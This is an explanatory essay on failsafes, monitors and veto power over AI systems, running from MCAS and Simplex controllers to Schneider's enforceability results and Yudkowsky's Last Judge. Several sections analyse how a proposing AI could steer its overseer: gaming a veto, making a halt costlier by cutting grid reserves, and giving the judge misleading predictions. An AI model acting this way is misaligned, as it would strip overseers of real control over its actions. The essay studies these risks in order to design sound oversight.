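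Boeing's redesign, which the US Federal Aviation Administration approved in 2020, addressed these faults. MCAS now compares readings from two sensors and switches off for the rest of the flight if they differ too much. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and it can never move the tailplane further than the pilots can offset by pulling back on the column. This last limit resembles Sha's rule because it keeps the aircraft in a condition from which the pilots can recover.

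Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, classify the MCAS crashes as *system failures*, which come from unexpected interactions between parts that may each work as specified. A broken part sometimes triggers the interaction. The MCAS software responded to the sensor as specified, but its designers had defined the system too narrowly and had not properly accounted for how the software, the alarms and the crew would affect one another.

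### Envelopes and circuit breakers

A calculation like the one for the wall gives a *provable safety envelope*, a set of limits within which the primary system can't cause a particular kind of harm. In *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes*, Manheim (2018) argues that people can prove such limits only when they fully know the system's dynamics, meaning how its state changes over time and in response to actions. He starts from the problem that human supervisors are too slow to check each decision of a machine-learning system, and that slowing the system to their speed would defeat much of the purpose of using it.

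His example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for self-driving cars. Each car may drive in any way as long as it keeps enough distance to stop if the car in front brakes as hard as physically possible. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, and the one in front can slow by at most 8 metres per second every second, so it travels at least 25 metres before stopping. If the car behind has the same brakes and monitor as the vehicle in the wall example, it needs 54.35 metres to stop, so the gap must be at least 29.35 metres.

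If every car follows the rules, it is possible to prove that they will never collide, but the proof assumes a limit on how quickly the car in front can slow down. If that car hits a stationary lorry, it will stop much faster than it could by braking, and the gap behind it may be too small. Human behaviour is even harder to put limits on than braking, so a similar proof for an AI that gives financial advice or negotiates contracts would be much harder to find.

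Manheim also discusses a simpler method, the *circuit breaker*, such as the limits stock markets set on how far prices can move. A circuit breaker needs no model of the market, but it therefore gives a much weaker guarantee. Traders can still use algorithms to start a price movement and draw other algorithms into it, which Manheim takes as evidence that these limits don't prevent all failures.

His own proposal, the *dynamic safety envelope*, lies between these two. Automated tools monitor conditions, and people help adjust the limits at a pace they can manage. He imagines a program that bans propaganda accounts and learns from live data. An attacker could post messages that teach it to ban innocent users. If another program detected a sudden change in how the suspicious accounts behaved, the banning program could pause, or stop learning from the new data, until somebody had reviewed it.

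This would let people supervise a fast system without approving every decision. Manheim suggested that a regulator or an industry group, rather than the company running the system, could set the limits. He knew of no existing example and called the idea a stop-gap. An attacker who changed tactics gradually might never trigger a review. Limits that the regulator can tighten at any time also bring the failsafe closer to directing the AI, as repeated vetoes do.

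### Learned controllers

Engineers now apply Simplex to controllers that learn from data, because such controllers are very hard to verify. Bloomfield and Rushby write that critical systems typically need to fail less than once in a billion demands. Testing alone can't establish such a low failure rate, and nobody understands the inner workings of a learned system well enough to provide the missing evidence. They recommend putting as little trust as possible in the AI and guarding it with simpler systems.

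*Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) describes two such designs. The Neural Simplex Architecture uses a neural network as the complex controller and switches to a verified controller when it can no longer guarantee safety. The Distributed Simplex Architecture gives each member of a group, such as a swarm of drones, its own local safeguard. The group's safety then depends on how the safeguards interact. For example, two drones swerving to avoid a third might hit each other if their safeguards accounted for only the third.

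In most real systems, the switching point doesn't come from a simple formula like the one for the wall. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes monitors that use *reachability analysis* to calculate, while the system runs, which states it could reach next. The analysis has to finish before the next decision is due. If there isn't time for a precise answer, the monitor can use a cautious estimate, but it will then take over more often than necessary. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* points out that designers also have to work out a new switching rule for each use.

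*GURU* (2026) extends the pattern to a hierarchy of AI agents for engineering and operations. The learned agents do the complex work, and the trusted fallback is a validated tool, such as an algorithm that detects and avoids other aircraft. Explicit rules determine which is used. The approach works best for tasks that already have a trusted tool.

AI systems already fly modified F-16s in tests. DARPA, the US military's research agency, describes these as experiments with a human "on the loop", meaning a person supervises the AI and can step in. A supervisor may be able to stop a bad plan that unfolds over several minutes, but would have little time to react to a collision that Auto GCAS would prevent at the last instant.

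For many learned systems, the hardest part is giving the simple failsafe reliable information. Auto GCAS can use a stored map because the terrain is fixed. A self-driving car has to recognise pedestrians and other vehicles, and Bloomfield and Rushby point out that it is difficult to build a guard for this without using AI for perception. They suggest combining different kinds of perception, limiting the conditions in which the car operates, and guarding the AI-based guards with simpler ones. A bumper switch would be a simple guard, but it would stop the car only after a collision.

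## What software monitors and vetoes can enforce by blocking alone

Many software monitors can block what a program is about to do but cannot make it do anything. Computer scientists and control engineers have proved which rules such a monitor can guarantee. Blocking cannot make a program finish a useful job, but someone who blocks often enough can choose what the program ends up doing.

### Monitors that can only terminate a program

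*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies monitors that follow a program's steps one at a time and terminate the program when it is about to break a rule. Firewalls are one example. The monitor's decision can depend on what the program has done so far and what it is about to do, but not on what it will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program must not send messages after it has read a file, in case it leaks the contents. The monitor only has to remember whether the program has read a file yet. The sequence of steps a program takes is its *trace*, and the monitor treats these two traces differently:

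- *send, read, calculate*: the monitor lets every step through, because the only message comes before the file.
- *send, read, calculate, send*: the monitor terminates the program just before the second message.

This rule is a *safety property*, meaning that it forbids some bad thing from ever happening. Schneider proved that monitors of this type can enforce only safety properties. Formally, if a trace *s* breaks a safety property, there is a number *i* such that the first *i* steps of *s*, followed by any continuation, also break it, so nothing the program does after those steps can undo the violation.

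The proof uses three facts about the monitor:

1. It sees only one trace, so it must be possible to tell from each trace alone whether the program obeyed the rule.
2. The program might stop at any moment. If the trace so far would break the rule, the monitor can't let it through in the hope that later steps will fix it.
3. The monitor has to act at some particular time, so every violation must show up after a finite number of steps.

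A rule that something good must eventually happen is a *liveness property*, and it fails the third condition. Suppose the AI that runs a power grid must eventually restore power to a hospital. However long the hospital has been without power, the AI could still restore it at the next step, so the monitor can never detect that the AI has broken the rule. If the monitor terminated the AI, the AI would never restore the power.

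Schneider gives a commercial example of the same problem. After a customer pays, a monitor can block everything the seller tries to do except provide the service. It allows the trace *pay, serve* and stops *pay, advertise* before the second step. But if the seller takes the money and then does nothing, the monitor has no step to block, and the customer never gets the service.

Rules about leaking information can fail the first condition. If a program prints the number 7, it may be revealing a secret, or it may print 7 whatever the secret is. To tell which, a monitor would need to know what the program would have done with a different secret, and it can't learn that from one trace. A monitor can enforce a stricter rule instead, such as a ban on printing anything after reading the secret, but it will then block some harmless programs. A rule that an AI must behave the same way whether or not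 anyone is testing it has the same problem, because checking it requires comparing one trace with another.

Blocking also can't enforce some safety properties. Schneider considers a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a shared resource. A violation occurs at a definite time, but terminating the program doesn't stop the clock, so the wait continues. If the rule counts the program's steps instead of seconds, terminating the program does enforce it, because the program takes no more steps.

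A failsafe can enforce a deadline by blocking alone only if stopping counts as meeting it. For example, a monitor that can cut off a furnace's fuel can enforce a ten-second limit on how long the furnace burns without a flame check. It can't enforce a rule that a cooling pump must start within ten seconds of an alarm, because it can't start the pump.

Stopping a program early never breaks a safety property. A monitor that stopped every program before its first step would therefore enforce every safety property that can be satisfied, but it would also prevent all useful work. Schneider points out this extreme case, which shows that a monitor can enforce a rule and still stop programs that would not have broken it. He also shows that several monitors used together enforce all of their rules, because any one of them can stop the program.

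The result assumes that the program can't alter the monitor and that the monitor observes every relevant step. The second assumption is hard to meet because a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them deep in its code. If the designers overlook one, the program can leak the file's contents even if the monitor works as designed.

### Monitors that can withhold or add actions

In *Edit automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) studied monitors that can do more than terminate a program. An *edit automaton* can also suppress an action while the program keeps running, insert an action the program didn't request, or hold an action back and release it later.

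Suppose the grid AI needs to move a hospital from line A to line B. It has to disconnect A before it connects B, because joining the two lines would be dangerous. The rule is that the command *connect B* must immediately follow every *disconnect A*, so that the hospital loses power for only an instant.

The trace *disconnect A, connect B* obeys this rule, but its first step alone does not. A monitor that can only terminate the AI therefore has no good option at the first step. If it allows the disconnection and the AI then stops, the hospital is left without power. If it terminates the AI, it blocks a switch that the rule allows.

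An edit automaton can hold back *disconnect A* until it sees the AI's next order. If that order is *connect B*, the automaton sends both in the right sequence. If it is something else, such as *raise output*, the automaton drops the disconnection and sends only the new order. The hospital keeps its power in both cases, even though the rule isn't a safety property.

The edit automaton can enforce more because it can delay its decision until the program's next step is known. Schneider had considered monitors that replace a forbidden step with an acceptable one, but he regarded this as not materially different from terminating the program.

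Waiting works only if the AI can continue without the result of the delayed action. If the AI needs to check a meter after disconnecting A, it will wait for a reading that never comes, while the monitor waits for the AI's next order. Waiting also fails when an action has to happen immediately. The monitor could instead let the disconnection through and, if the AI then failed to connect B, insert that action itself.

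Ligatti and colleagues set two conditions for enforcing a rule properly. *Soundness* means that everything the monitor lets out obeys the rule. *Transparency* means that if the program already obeys the rule, the monitor doesn't change the effect of the program's actions. Without transparency, a monitor could discard all of the AI's orders and run the grid with its own, which might obey every rule.

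Even with both conditions, any lawful replacement is sound once the AI breaks a rule, which leaves the monitor a lot of freedom. It could respond to one forbidden order by changing how the whole grid is run. Designers who want a failsafe that corrects without directing therefore need to limit what it can insert. The F-16's collision-avoidance system, for example, can perform only one manoeuvre.

### Events that a supervisor cannot prevent

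Control engineers had already studied a similar problem in factories and communication networks. Ramadge and Wonham set out a theory of controllers called *supervisors* in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (1987), then surveyed the theory and what had followed from it in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989).

A supervisor watches the events in a system. It can veto some of them by disabling them for any length of time, but it can't force any event to happen. It also can't disable some events, such as a machine breaking down or a network losing a message.

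Because the supervisor can't disable some events, it can't enforce every set of behaviours that designers might choose. The set has to be *controllable*, which means that the events the supervisor can't disable never take the system out of it. Let *L* be the set of all event sequences that could physically happen, and let *K* be the set that the designers accept. If *w* is the beginning of a sequence in *K*, *u* is an event that the supervisor can't disable, and *w* followed by *u* is in *L*, then that longer sequence must also be the beginning of a sequence in *K*.

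Ramadge and Wonham use a machine that can be idle, working or broken. Its events are *start*, *finish*, *break down* and *repair*. If the supervisor can disable only *start*, it can enforce the first of these rules but not the second:

- **The machine must not start again after a breakdown.** In the trace *start, break down, repair*, the supervisor disables *start* after the breakdown and never enables it again. Everything it needs to prevent is under its control.
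- **The machine must work but never break down.** After *start*, the next event might be *break down*, and the supervisor can't disable it. The rule is not controllable.

When the acceptable set isn't controllable, it always contains a single largest controllable set, which gives the system as much freedom as possible while keeping to the rule. This set may contain nothing useful. If the designers drop the requirement that the machine must work and ask only that it never breaks down, the largest controllable set contains no events, because the supervisor has to stop the machine from ever starting.

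A failsafe may also have to block a harmless step because of what could follow. If it can't recall sent messages, it has to act before the AI sends them. If it can't inspect messages either, it may have to cut off the AI's network access altogether.

Another of their examples has a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms. Each door is one-way and only one of the animals can use it. The supervisor can close every door except one of the cat's. It has to prevent the animals from being in the same room at the same time, while always leaving each a way back to its starting room.

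The least restrictive supervisor begins with both animals free to leave. If the cat goes first, the supervisor shuts the mouse in and lets the cat roam the rest of the maze. If the mouse goes first, the supervisor shuts the cat in and lets the mouse into only the rooms it can return from. But the supervisor can't make either animal go home, so if the cat stays in another room, the mouse could be shut in indefinitely.

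Combining supervisors is also riskier than Schneider's result about combining monitors might suggest. For example, one supervisor might let a robot arm move only after a conveyor belt has started, while another lets the belt start only after the arm has moved. The factory can work under either supervisor alone, but under both, neither the arm nor the belt can ever move.

Basin et al. (2012) added the distinction between events a monitor can prevent and events it can only observe to Schneider's theory. A monitor can observe a clock tick but can't prevent it, so it can't enforce the rule about starting the cooling pump within ten seconds. It could instead keep the furnace from lighting until the pump was running.

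### How repeated vetoes select a plan

A supervisor that blocks every action except one determines what the system does, if it acts at all. A person with a veto can similarly gain control over an AI's plans, even if they never suggest one.

Suppose an AI picks a plan at random from 1,024 equally likely ones, and picks again from the full set each time the overseer rejects one. If the overseer rejects everything except a single favourite, it will take 1,024 tries on average to get that plan. Selecting one plan from 1,024 takes ten *bits* of information, equivalent to ten yes-or-no answers, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The overseer has therefore made ten bits of choice by vetoing, the same as if they had ordered the plan directly.

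A less demanding overseer who accepts any of the best 32 of 1,024 plans needs 32 tries on average, and the choice amounts to five bits. In general, an overseer who accepts a fraction *p* of the plans needs 1/*p* tries on average, and the choice amounts to log₂(1/*p*) bits.

Capping the number of vetoes limits this kind of control. If the overseer has *n* vetoes and the AI halts after the last one, the process can end in *n* + 1 ways, because the overseer either accepts one of the *n* plans or vetoes them all. The overseer's decisions can therefore supply at most log₂(*n* + 1) bits of information.

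| Vetoes available | Ways the process can end | Most bits of choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 31 | 32 | 5 |
| 1,023 | 1,024 | 10 |

A single final veto supplies at most one bit of information, which is the idea behind the Last Judge, a proposed veto over a superintelligence. A rarely used veto supplies even less on average, about 0.08 bits per decision if the overseer vetoes one plan in 100. One bit can still decide whether a city has electricity, because the number of bits measures how finely someone can choose between outcomes, not how much the choice matters.

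Time also limits how much an overseer can do. A person who spent five minutes on each plan would need about 85 hours to read 1,024 plans. An automated overseer that checked one plan a second would take 17 minutes, so replacing a person with software could make vetoing fast enough to be a practical way of directing the AI.

The AI can also speed up the search by learning from the rejections. Suppose the 1,024 plans differ only in price, and the overseer says "too expensive" or "too cheap" with each veto. If the AI always proposes the middle of the remaining range, it will find the overseer's favourite in at most eleven tries. An AI with a favourite of its own could instead keep offering slightly different versions of the same plan until the overseer gave in.

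### Steering with a threat

An overseer can also influence an AI without using the veto. Suppose the overseer of the grid AI says they will halt any plan that burns coal. An AI that acts to keep itself running will leave coal out of its plans. An auditor who only counted vetoes in the logs would find none and conclude that the overseer had no influence. Someone who can halt a model and set conditions for restarting it has similar influence.

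An overseer can get around a limit on the number of vetoes by making a threat. If the overseer says they will reject everything except plan 7, and the AI prefers plan 7 to a halt, the AI will propose plan 7. The overseer has then picked one plan out of 1,024, a ten-bit choice, without using their single veto. The one-bit limit on a single veto therefore applies only if the AI chooses its plan without considering how the overseer is likely to use the veto.

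### The advantage of making the proposal

Whoever makes the proposals can also influence whoever holds the veto. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied local votes on public spending. An official, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget, and the voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending falls to a level the law has already fixed, which may be zero. The voters can't choose the budget they would like best unless the official proposes it.

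Suppose an AI proposes how much to spend on new power lines, in millions. Halting the AI means spending 0. The overseer would like to spend 3, the AI would like to spend 8, and each prefers whatever is closest to their own figure. The AI can work out its best proposal like this:

1. A halt would leave the overseer 3 away from their preferred figure.
2. A plan to spend 6 would also leave the overseer 3 away, so they would like it no less than a halt. They would reject anything higher.
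3. The AI wants to get as close to 8 as it can, so it proposes 6.

Romer and Rosenthal assume that voters accept a proposal when they are indifferent, so by the same rule the overseer accepts 6. An AI could avoid the tie by proposing 5.9 instead. The veto helps a little, because the AI would otherwise have spent 8. But the AI still spends twice what the overseer wanted, and the overseer is no better off than after a halt.

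The result depends on how bad a halt would be for the overseer. If a halt is as bad as a figure *d* away from the one they prefer, the overseer will accept anything up to 3 + *d*.

| How bad a halt is for the overseer | Most they would accept | What the AI proposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 8 | 8 |
| 7 | 10 | 8 |

When halting does serious harm, whoever makes the proposals therefore gains power. Romer and Rosenthal illustrate this with a department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more voters will agree to spend on a new one. They also reach the odd conclusion that most voters may be better off if officials can raise some tax without asking them. Voters could then reject a proposal more easily, because doing so would no longer leave them with no service at all.

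They suggested a test using school districts in Oregon, where the law let each district raise a certain amount without a vote, based on its spending in 1916. If the model is right, a district that spent little in 1916 should now spend more than an otherwise similar district that spent a lot, because its voters have more to lose from a rejection. They were still working on the test when they published the paper.

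In their model, the official can't change what happens after a rejection, but an AI might be able to, for instance by cutting the grid's spare capacity. If that raised the cost of a halt from 3 to 5, the AI could spend the full 8, and the overseer's veto would make no difference.

Engineers can counter this by giving the overseer a better fallback. If a simple backup controller could take over after a halt and reduce the loss from halting to 1, the AI would propose 4. The overseer gains even if they never use the backup, as long as the AI knows it works.

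The overseer could also threaten to halt any plan that spends more than 3. The AI would rather spend 3 than nothing, so it would give in if it believed the threat. But if it proposed 5 anyway, halting the plan would hurt the overseer, because spending nothing is 3 away from their preferred figure of 3, while 5 is only 2 away. An automatic failsafe with a fixed limit of 3 would be more believable because it would halt the plan even when that hurt the overseer. But whoever set the limit would in effect have chosen how much the AI spends.

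Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, acknowledges that the model places very restrictive assumptions on the political process. Its predictions depend on what each side wants and knows, on the rules, and on whether voters think ahead. For instance, the AI in the example knows exactly what the overseer will accept. Suppose instead that it thinks the overseer's preferred figure is equally likely to be 2 or 3, so that the most they would accept is either 4 or 6:

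- If it proposes 4, the overseer will certainly accept, and the AI ends up 4 away from its own preferred figure.
- If it proposes 6, it has an even chance of ending up 2 away or of a halt that leaves it 8 away, an average of 5.

An AI that wants to minimize this average will propose 4. An overseer may therefore do better by keeping their limits secret, although a threat works only if the AI knows about it.

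Repeated proposals don't help the AI against this single overseer. Once they have agreed to spend 6, the overseer will reject any increase. A committee that decides by majority may be much weaker. Suppose three departments each have three hours a day on a shared computer, and the AI wants all nine hours for itself. The AI needs two votes for any change, and each department accepts a proposal that doesn't reduce its own time:

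1. The AI proposes to take the third department's hours. The first two lose nothing and agree.
2. It proposes to take the second department's hours. The first loses nothing, the third has nothing left to lose, and both agree.
3. It proposes to take the first department's hours, and the other two agree.

These departments are short-sighted, but looking ahead might not protect them. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models voters who do think ahead and a proposer who can make a series of proposals but can't commit to future ones. In this model, the proposer still gets her favourite outcome from any starting point, under a condition that holds in many problems about dividing resources. If every department had a veto, the third could have blocked the AI's first proposal, but any one department could also block a change that the other two badly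 needed.

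## The Last Judge, a one-bit veto over a superintelligence

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) that one person, the *Last Judge*, might hold a single veto over a superintelligence. Before the AI started work, the judge would look at a prediction of what it would do to the world, then answer 1 to let it go ahead or 0 to stop it. The judge has very little room to direct the AI, because they answer once and can't ask for changes.

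### The goal the judge would check

The paper is mainly about what goal to give a superintelligence. Yudkowsky's answer was *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV). The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would then act where those wishes agreed. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and decides to take box A, but the diamond is in box B, so his *volition* is to have box B. To *extrapolate* a volition is to work out what someone would want after changes like learning which box holds the diamond.

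The AI would do this for all of humanity, but many wishes would still conflict. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, gives the example of people who all want to stay alive but disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should protect their lives and let them choose their own toppings.

Yudkowsky meant CEV as a starting point. The first program would work out what extrapolated humanity wanted in its place, so that the programmers didn't have to settle moral questions for everyone forever. If people turned out not to want CEV at all, the AI would replace itself or shut down. But an AI that extrapolated people's wishes wrongly would use the same wrong result to decide whether to stop, so this provision is not an independent failsafe, as the Last Judge is meant to be.

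### Why someone should look, and why they might get it wrong

Yudkowsky based his argument for a check on a general safety rule, that people should trust nothing until they have seen it work better than they do. Parts that work well separately may still fail when combined. He didn't want anyone to set the AI irrevocably in motion until it was significantly better than its programmers at checking whether such an AI works sensibly. He thought a finished theory of safe AI would probably settle whether this check had to include a Last Judge.

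He argues against a Last Judge because a judge from the present might be horrified by a good future and veto it. He imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Even most abolitionists, he writes, would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might begin to doubt abolition if it led to this. He expects something in humanity's future to horrify people today however well things go, since moral views will keep improving. A tolerant judge would be less likely to veto a good future, but still could.

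In one of Yudkowsky's hypothetical cases, a future civilisation decides that infants have the right to develop in their own way, even if they never become human adults. The judge would see grieving parents, read careful philosophical arguments for the policy, and have to decide whether the policy justified shutting down the AI. Yudkowsky didn't expect this to happen, but he admitted that if he wrote down ten such questions, he wouldn't answer all ten correctly. The judge also couldn't reject only this policy, because the one-bit veto applies to the whole future.

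Arbital illustrates the same dilemma with ancient Greeks who build a superintelligence. If they look at the predicted future, they may veto it because it has no glorious deaths in combat, but if they refuse to look on principle, a mistake in their program might turn their world into paperclips.

### Off switches without steering wheels

Yudkowsky thought programmers had a duty not to adjust a CEV once it was running, because that would amount to taking over the world. They could still refuse to go ahead. "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not," Yudkowsky wrote. The programmers could shut the AI down themselves, vote on whether to do so, or leave the decision to a Last Judge.

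Yudkowsky kept to this rule even when a reader objected that if 80% of people had selfish extrapolated wishes, they might vote to take all influence away from the other 20%. He agreed that CEV allowed this, but he refused to add a list of protected rights because he expected to get at least three out of ten wrong and didn't think he should decide for humanity. The most he would accept was a judge who could reject a terrible outcome without choosing another.

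If the judge said no, the programmers could try a different definition of what people want. Yudkowsky would allow about three tries, which he counted as 1.6 bits of influence (log₂3 ≈ 1.6). Including the option of rejecting all three makes four outcomes, or two bits. He set the limit to keep programmers from using repeated vetoes to select a future that suited them.

The limit also matters for safety. As Arbital points out, if a team needs a dozen tries, the version that finally passes will probably have hidden flaws rather than none. Suppose that out of every 100 versions a team might produce, one is good, nine have flaws the judge can't see, and ninety have flaws the judge can see. The chance that the judge approves a flawed version depends on how many tries the team gets:

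| Tries allowed | Chance of approving a flawed version | Chance of approving a good version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1% |
| 3 | 24% | 3% |
| No limit | 90% | 10% |

The judge rejects versions with visible flaws, but nine out of ten versions that pass are still bad. More tries make it more likely that a bad version gets through. Even one rejection should therefore make the team doubt its method. Yudkowsky advised programmers to rethink their whole strategy after the first failure, before trying again.

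Yudkowsky wrote that anyone could say no before the final launch and leave humanity no worse off. This is true if humanity can wait instead. But he also warned in the same paper that careless researchers elsewhere may build an AI that kills everyone. If they are close to building one, a veto could leave humanity much worse off, and the judge might have to approve a future they would otherwise reject.

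### Preventing things and bringing them about

Yudkowsky also proposed that, within CEV, the AI should need less agreement among people's extrapolated wishes to prevent something than to bring it about. Preventing one narrow kind of future leaves the others open, while steering humanity into one closes off nearly all the rest. With 1,024 equally likely futures, ruling one out takes about 0.0014 bits of choice, and selecting one takes ten.

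Uncertainty about what people would want adds to the difference between vetoing an action and directing one. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. Yudkowsky thinks this may be a poor reason to push people to fill their lives with cheesecake now, but it is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. A warning from a wiser version of yourself can be worth heeding even if you can't understand the reasoning, but an instruction to do something specific should meet a much higher standard.

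Later in the same paper, he demoted this rule to an optional one for a society that chose to go on living under CEV. He would include it in the first program only if it didn't get in the way of replacing that program. He worried that the rule made it too hard to move beyond the programmers' first attempt. For example, if the first program contained a bad rule and 15% of extrapolated humanity could block any replacement, the bad rule might stay forever.

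A veto that is easy to use protects whatever is already in place, including mistakes. The Last Judge largely avoids this problem because it acts before the program starts, so its veto leaves the world without that AI. A veto inside a running CEV could leave a flawed AI in place.

### What the judge sees and what the judge can say

The judge needs a prediction of the future, and the obvious source is the AI awaiting approval. This is like a grid failsafe that reads the voltage from the AI's own data feed. An AI that misunderstood people's wishes might also describe the result misleadingly. Even an accurate prediction would be too large to inspect in full. Spending ten seconds on each of eight billion lives would take about 2,500 years. The judge would have to rely on samples or a summary, and whatever selected the samples would influence the verdict. Arbital adds that a simulated future could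 contain things that manipulate the mind of anyone who looks at it.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discusses a broader version of this check called *ratification*, in which people review an AI's plans before it carries them out. He treats it as one of the main choices in designing such an AI, along with its goals, how it makes decisions and how it forms beliefs. For an AI that will act on its own across the world, he suggests first building another AI that only answers questions, and asking it what the autonomous AI would do. The judge would then have a second source, although two AIs built with the same methods might make the same mistake.

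If the judge could explain why they rejected a future, the programmers could adjust the AI until it produced one they liked. Arbital therefore suggests that a rejection should give the programmers no information beyond the 0. It even describes a volunteer judge in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0. This would keep the judge from explaining a rejection, but it would also give them a strong reason to answer 1, which is dangerous because the effects of wrongly approving a future could be permanent.

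### Giving the veto to a project's supporters

In 2010 Yudkowsky considered giving the veto to the donors to his research institute instead of one person, weighting them by the share of their income they gave or by some other measure of effort. The AI would extrapolate their combined wishes, and the result could block the whole process but not control its details. He saw that CEV would then need another change to keep it from aiming for a future just good enough to escape the veto. An official who proposes the largest budget voters will accept uses the same strategy.

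Arbital gives a more detailed version for what it calls the "selfish bastards" problem. Suppose 90% of humanity would, even after extrapolation, approve of creating artificial people and hurting them. The people who contributed to the AI project might then regret having built it. The proposed procedure has four steps:

1. The AI extrapolates the wishes of everyone on Earth.
2. It extrapolates the wishes of the contributors, who can only accept or reject the first result. If they accept, the AI carries it out.
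3. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again. This time it leaves out any part of a person's decision-making that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if it had unchecked power.
4. The contributors accept or reject the second result. If they reject it too, the AI shuts down safely.

The process can end in three ways, so the contributors' votes supply at most 1.6 bits of information. Arbital's proposal is also meant to stop the contributors from steering the result by threatening to reject it. In the first step, the AI removes any worry about the coming vote from people's extrapolated thinking, so that they don't change their wishes to please the contributors. In the second, it removes any thought that the fallback might suit the contributors better, so that they reject the first result only if it is too horrible to allow.

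These rules limit the contributors' power over everyone else, but they make the veto less independent. The AI extrapolates the people who check its work and also decides which of their thoughts to remove. A fault in how it does this could affect both the plan and the vote on it.

### When the off-switch holder is extrapolated

*The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, examines this kind of veto in detail. In its scenario, the AI's builders extrapolate a wiser version of one person, Steve, and give that version an off switch for the AI. The wiser Steve should be less likely to reject a good future out of shock. The essay mainly argues that such a switch would not make it less urgent to work out which goals are safe to give an AI.

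Three of its objections don't depend on what kind of mind holds the switch. The switch might fail because the builders made it incorrectly. Reckless builders might remove it because they are certain their goal is right, and the people who decide on the launch may not be the cautious researchers who made it possible. Careful builders might disable it after it blocked several versions of the AI, especially if they feared that a rival was about to launch something terrible.

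The last of these can happen even if the builders reason sensibly. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that the switch is broken and always outputs 0, and a 30% chance that any given version of the AI is bad. A working switch rejects every bad version and accepts every good one. After one rejection, they should put the chance that the switch is broken at 27%. After three rejections, they should put it at 80%, and launching without the switch may look reasonable.

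This calculation assumes that the three versions go wrong independently. If they all depend on one assumption that could be mistaken, they are either all good or all bad. Three rejections are then no more evidence of a broken switch than one, and the chance that the switch is broken stays at 27%. Builders who overlook the shared assumption will overrule a switch that was probably right.

The essay argues at greater length that a switch may work as built and still not protect Steve. Suppose the builders are wrong about what a human mind is, so the mind they extrapolate from the details of Steve's neurons is not quite Steve. This mind understands what has happened and that the AI's goal is bad. But it knows it doesn't come from a human, and it feels so uncomfortable about interfering with a human project that it lets the launch go ahead. Steve wouldn't have felt this discomfort, but he wouldn't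 stop the launch either, because he doesn't understand what is wrong with the goal.

The AI wouldn't correct the error, even if it understood exactly how the builders went wrong, because their definitions set its goal, mistakes included. There are many ways to turn a person into a wiser mind, and the critic argues that none is objectively correct, so a more intelligent AI couldn't find the right one.

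The critic shows how an obvious safeguard, requiring the extrapolated mind to approve of the procedure that produced it, could backfire. Imagine a mind called Dave, who approves of any procedure that produces Dave. Suppose there are ten ways to extrapolate Steve. One produces Dave, and the other nine produce minds that object to any procedure that favours Daves. Because the approval requirement itself favours Daves, those nine object to the procedure and are excluded, which leaves Dave to speak for Steve.

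The same requirement can hide a mistake that the judge and the goal share. If the builders use extrapolation both to set the AI's goal and to create the judge, one false assumption could spoil both, a common-cause failure. A judge who saw the mistake would reject the goal, but would also disapprove of the procedure that created them. The requirement would exclude that judge, and the search would continue until it found one who didn't see the mistake.

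### Which objections apply to which judge

A present-day human judge avoids some of these problems but has others:

| Problem | Present-day judge | Extrapolated judge |
|---|---|---|
| The switch doesn't work | Possible | Possible |
| Reckless builders remove it | Possible | Possible |
| Careful builders disable it after repeated rejections | Possible | Possible |
| Having it encourages a launch | Possible | Possible |
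| The judge shares a mistake with the builders | Possible, by believing the same thing | Possible, and the procedure may build the mistake in |
| The judge's mind differs from the chosen person's | Doesn't apply | Possible |
| The procedure selects a judge who approves of it | Doesn't apply | Possible, if approval is required |
| The judge rejects a good future out of shock | Likely enough to worry Yudkowsky | Less likely, if the extrapolation works |

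A human judge has an advantage when the outcome is plainly terrible. Arbital credits Thomas Cederborg with finding such an outcome in a version of CEV where delegates negotiate on everyone's behalf. If they can't agree, a randomly chosen person decides everything. Suppose 1% of people truly want to create a hell for everyone else, and this hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. Without a deal, everyone else faces a 99% chance of gaining 1 and a 1% chance of losing 100, an average loss of 0.01. They would do better to give the 1% all the world's resources in return for being left unharmed.

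Yudkowsky accepted the objection in 2023 and wrote that anyone who couldn't reliably spot this flaw, possibly including himself, wasn't reliably smart enough to build CEV. An ordinary person who saw an accurate picture of the result would probably answer 0 without knowing any bargaining theory, but an extrapolated judge might understand the bargaining perfectly and still approve, as the mind made from Steve's neurons did.

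Any final veto can also do harm by making builders more willing to launch. *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* compares the veto to a seatbelt, which is dangerous to a driver who thinks it protects against every effect of a crash. If a team launches only because it trusts the veto, and the veto then fails, it has helped cause the disaster.

A working veto can create a different danger. The judge might reject every version of the AI with an obvious fault until the builders gave it a subtly terrible goal, which could lead to an outcome worse than the ones the judge had prevented.

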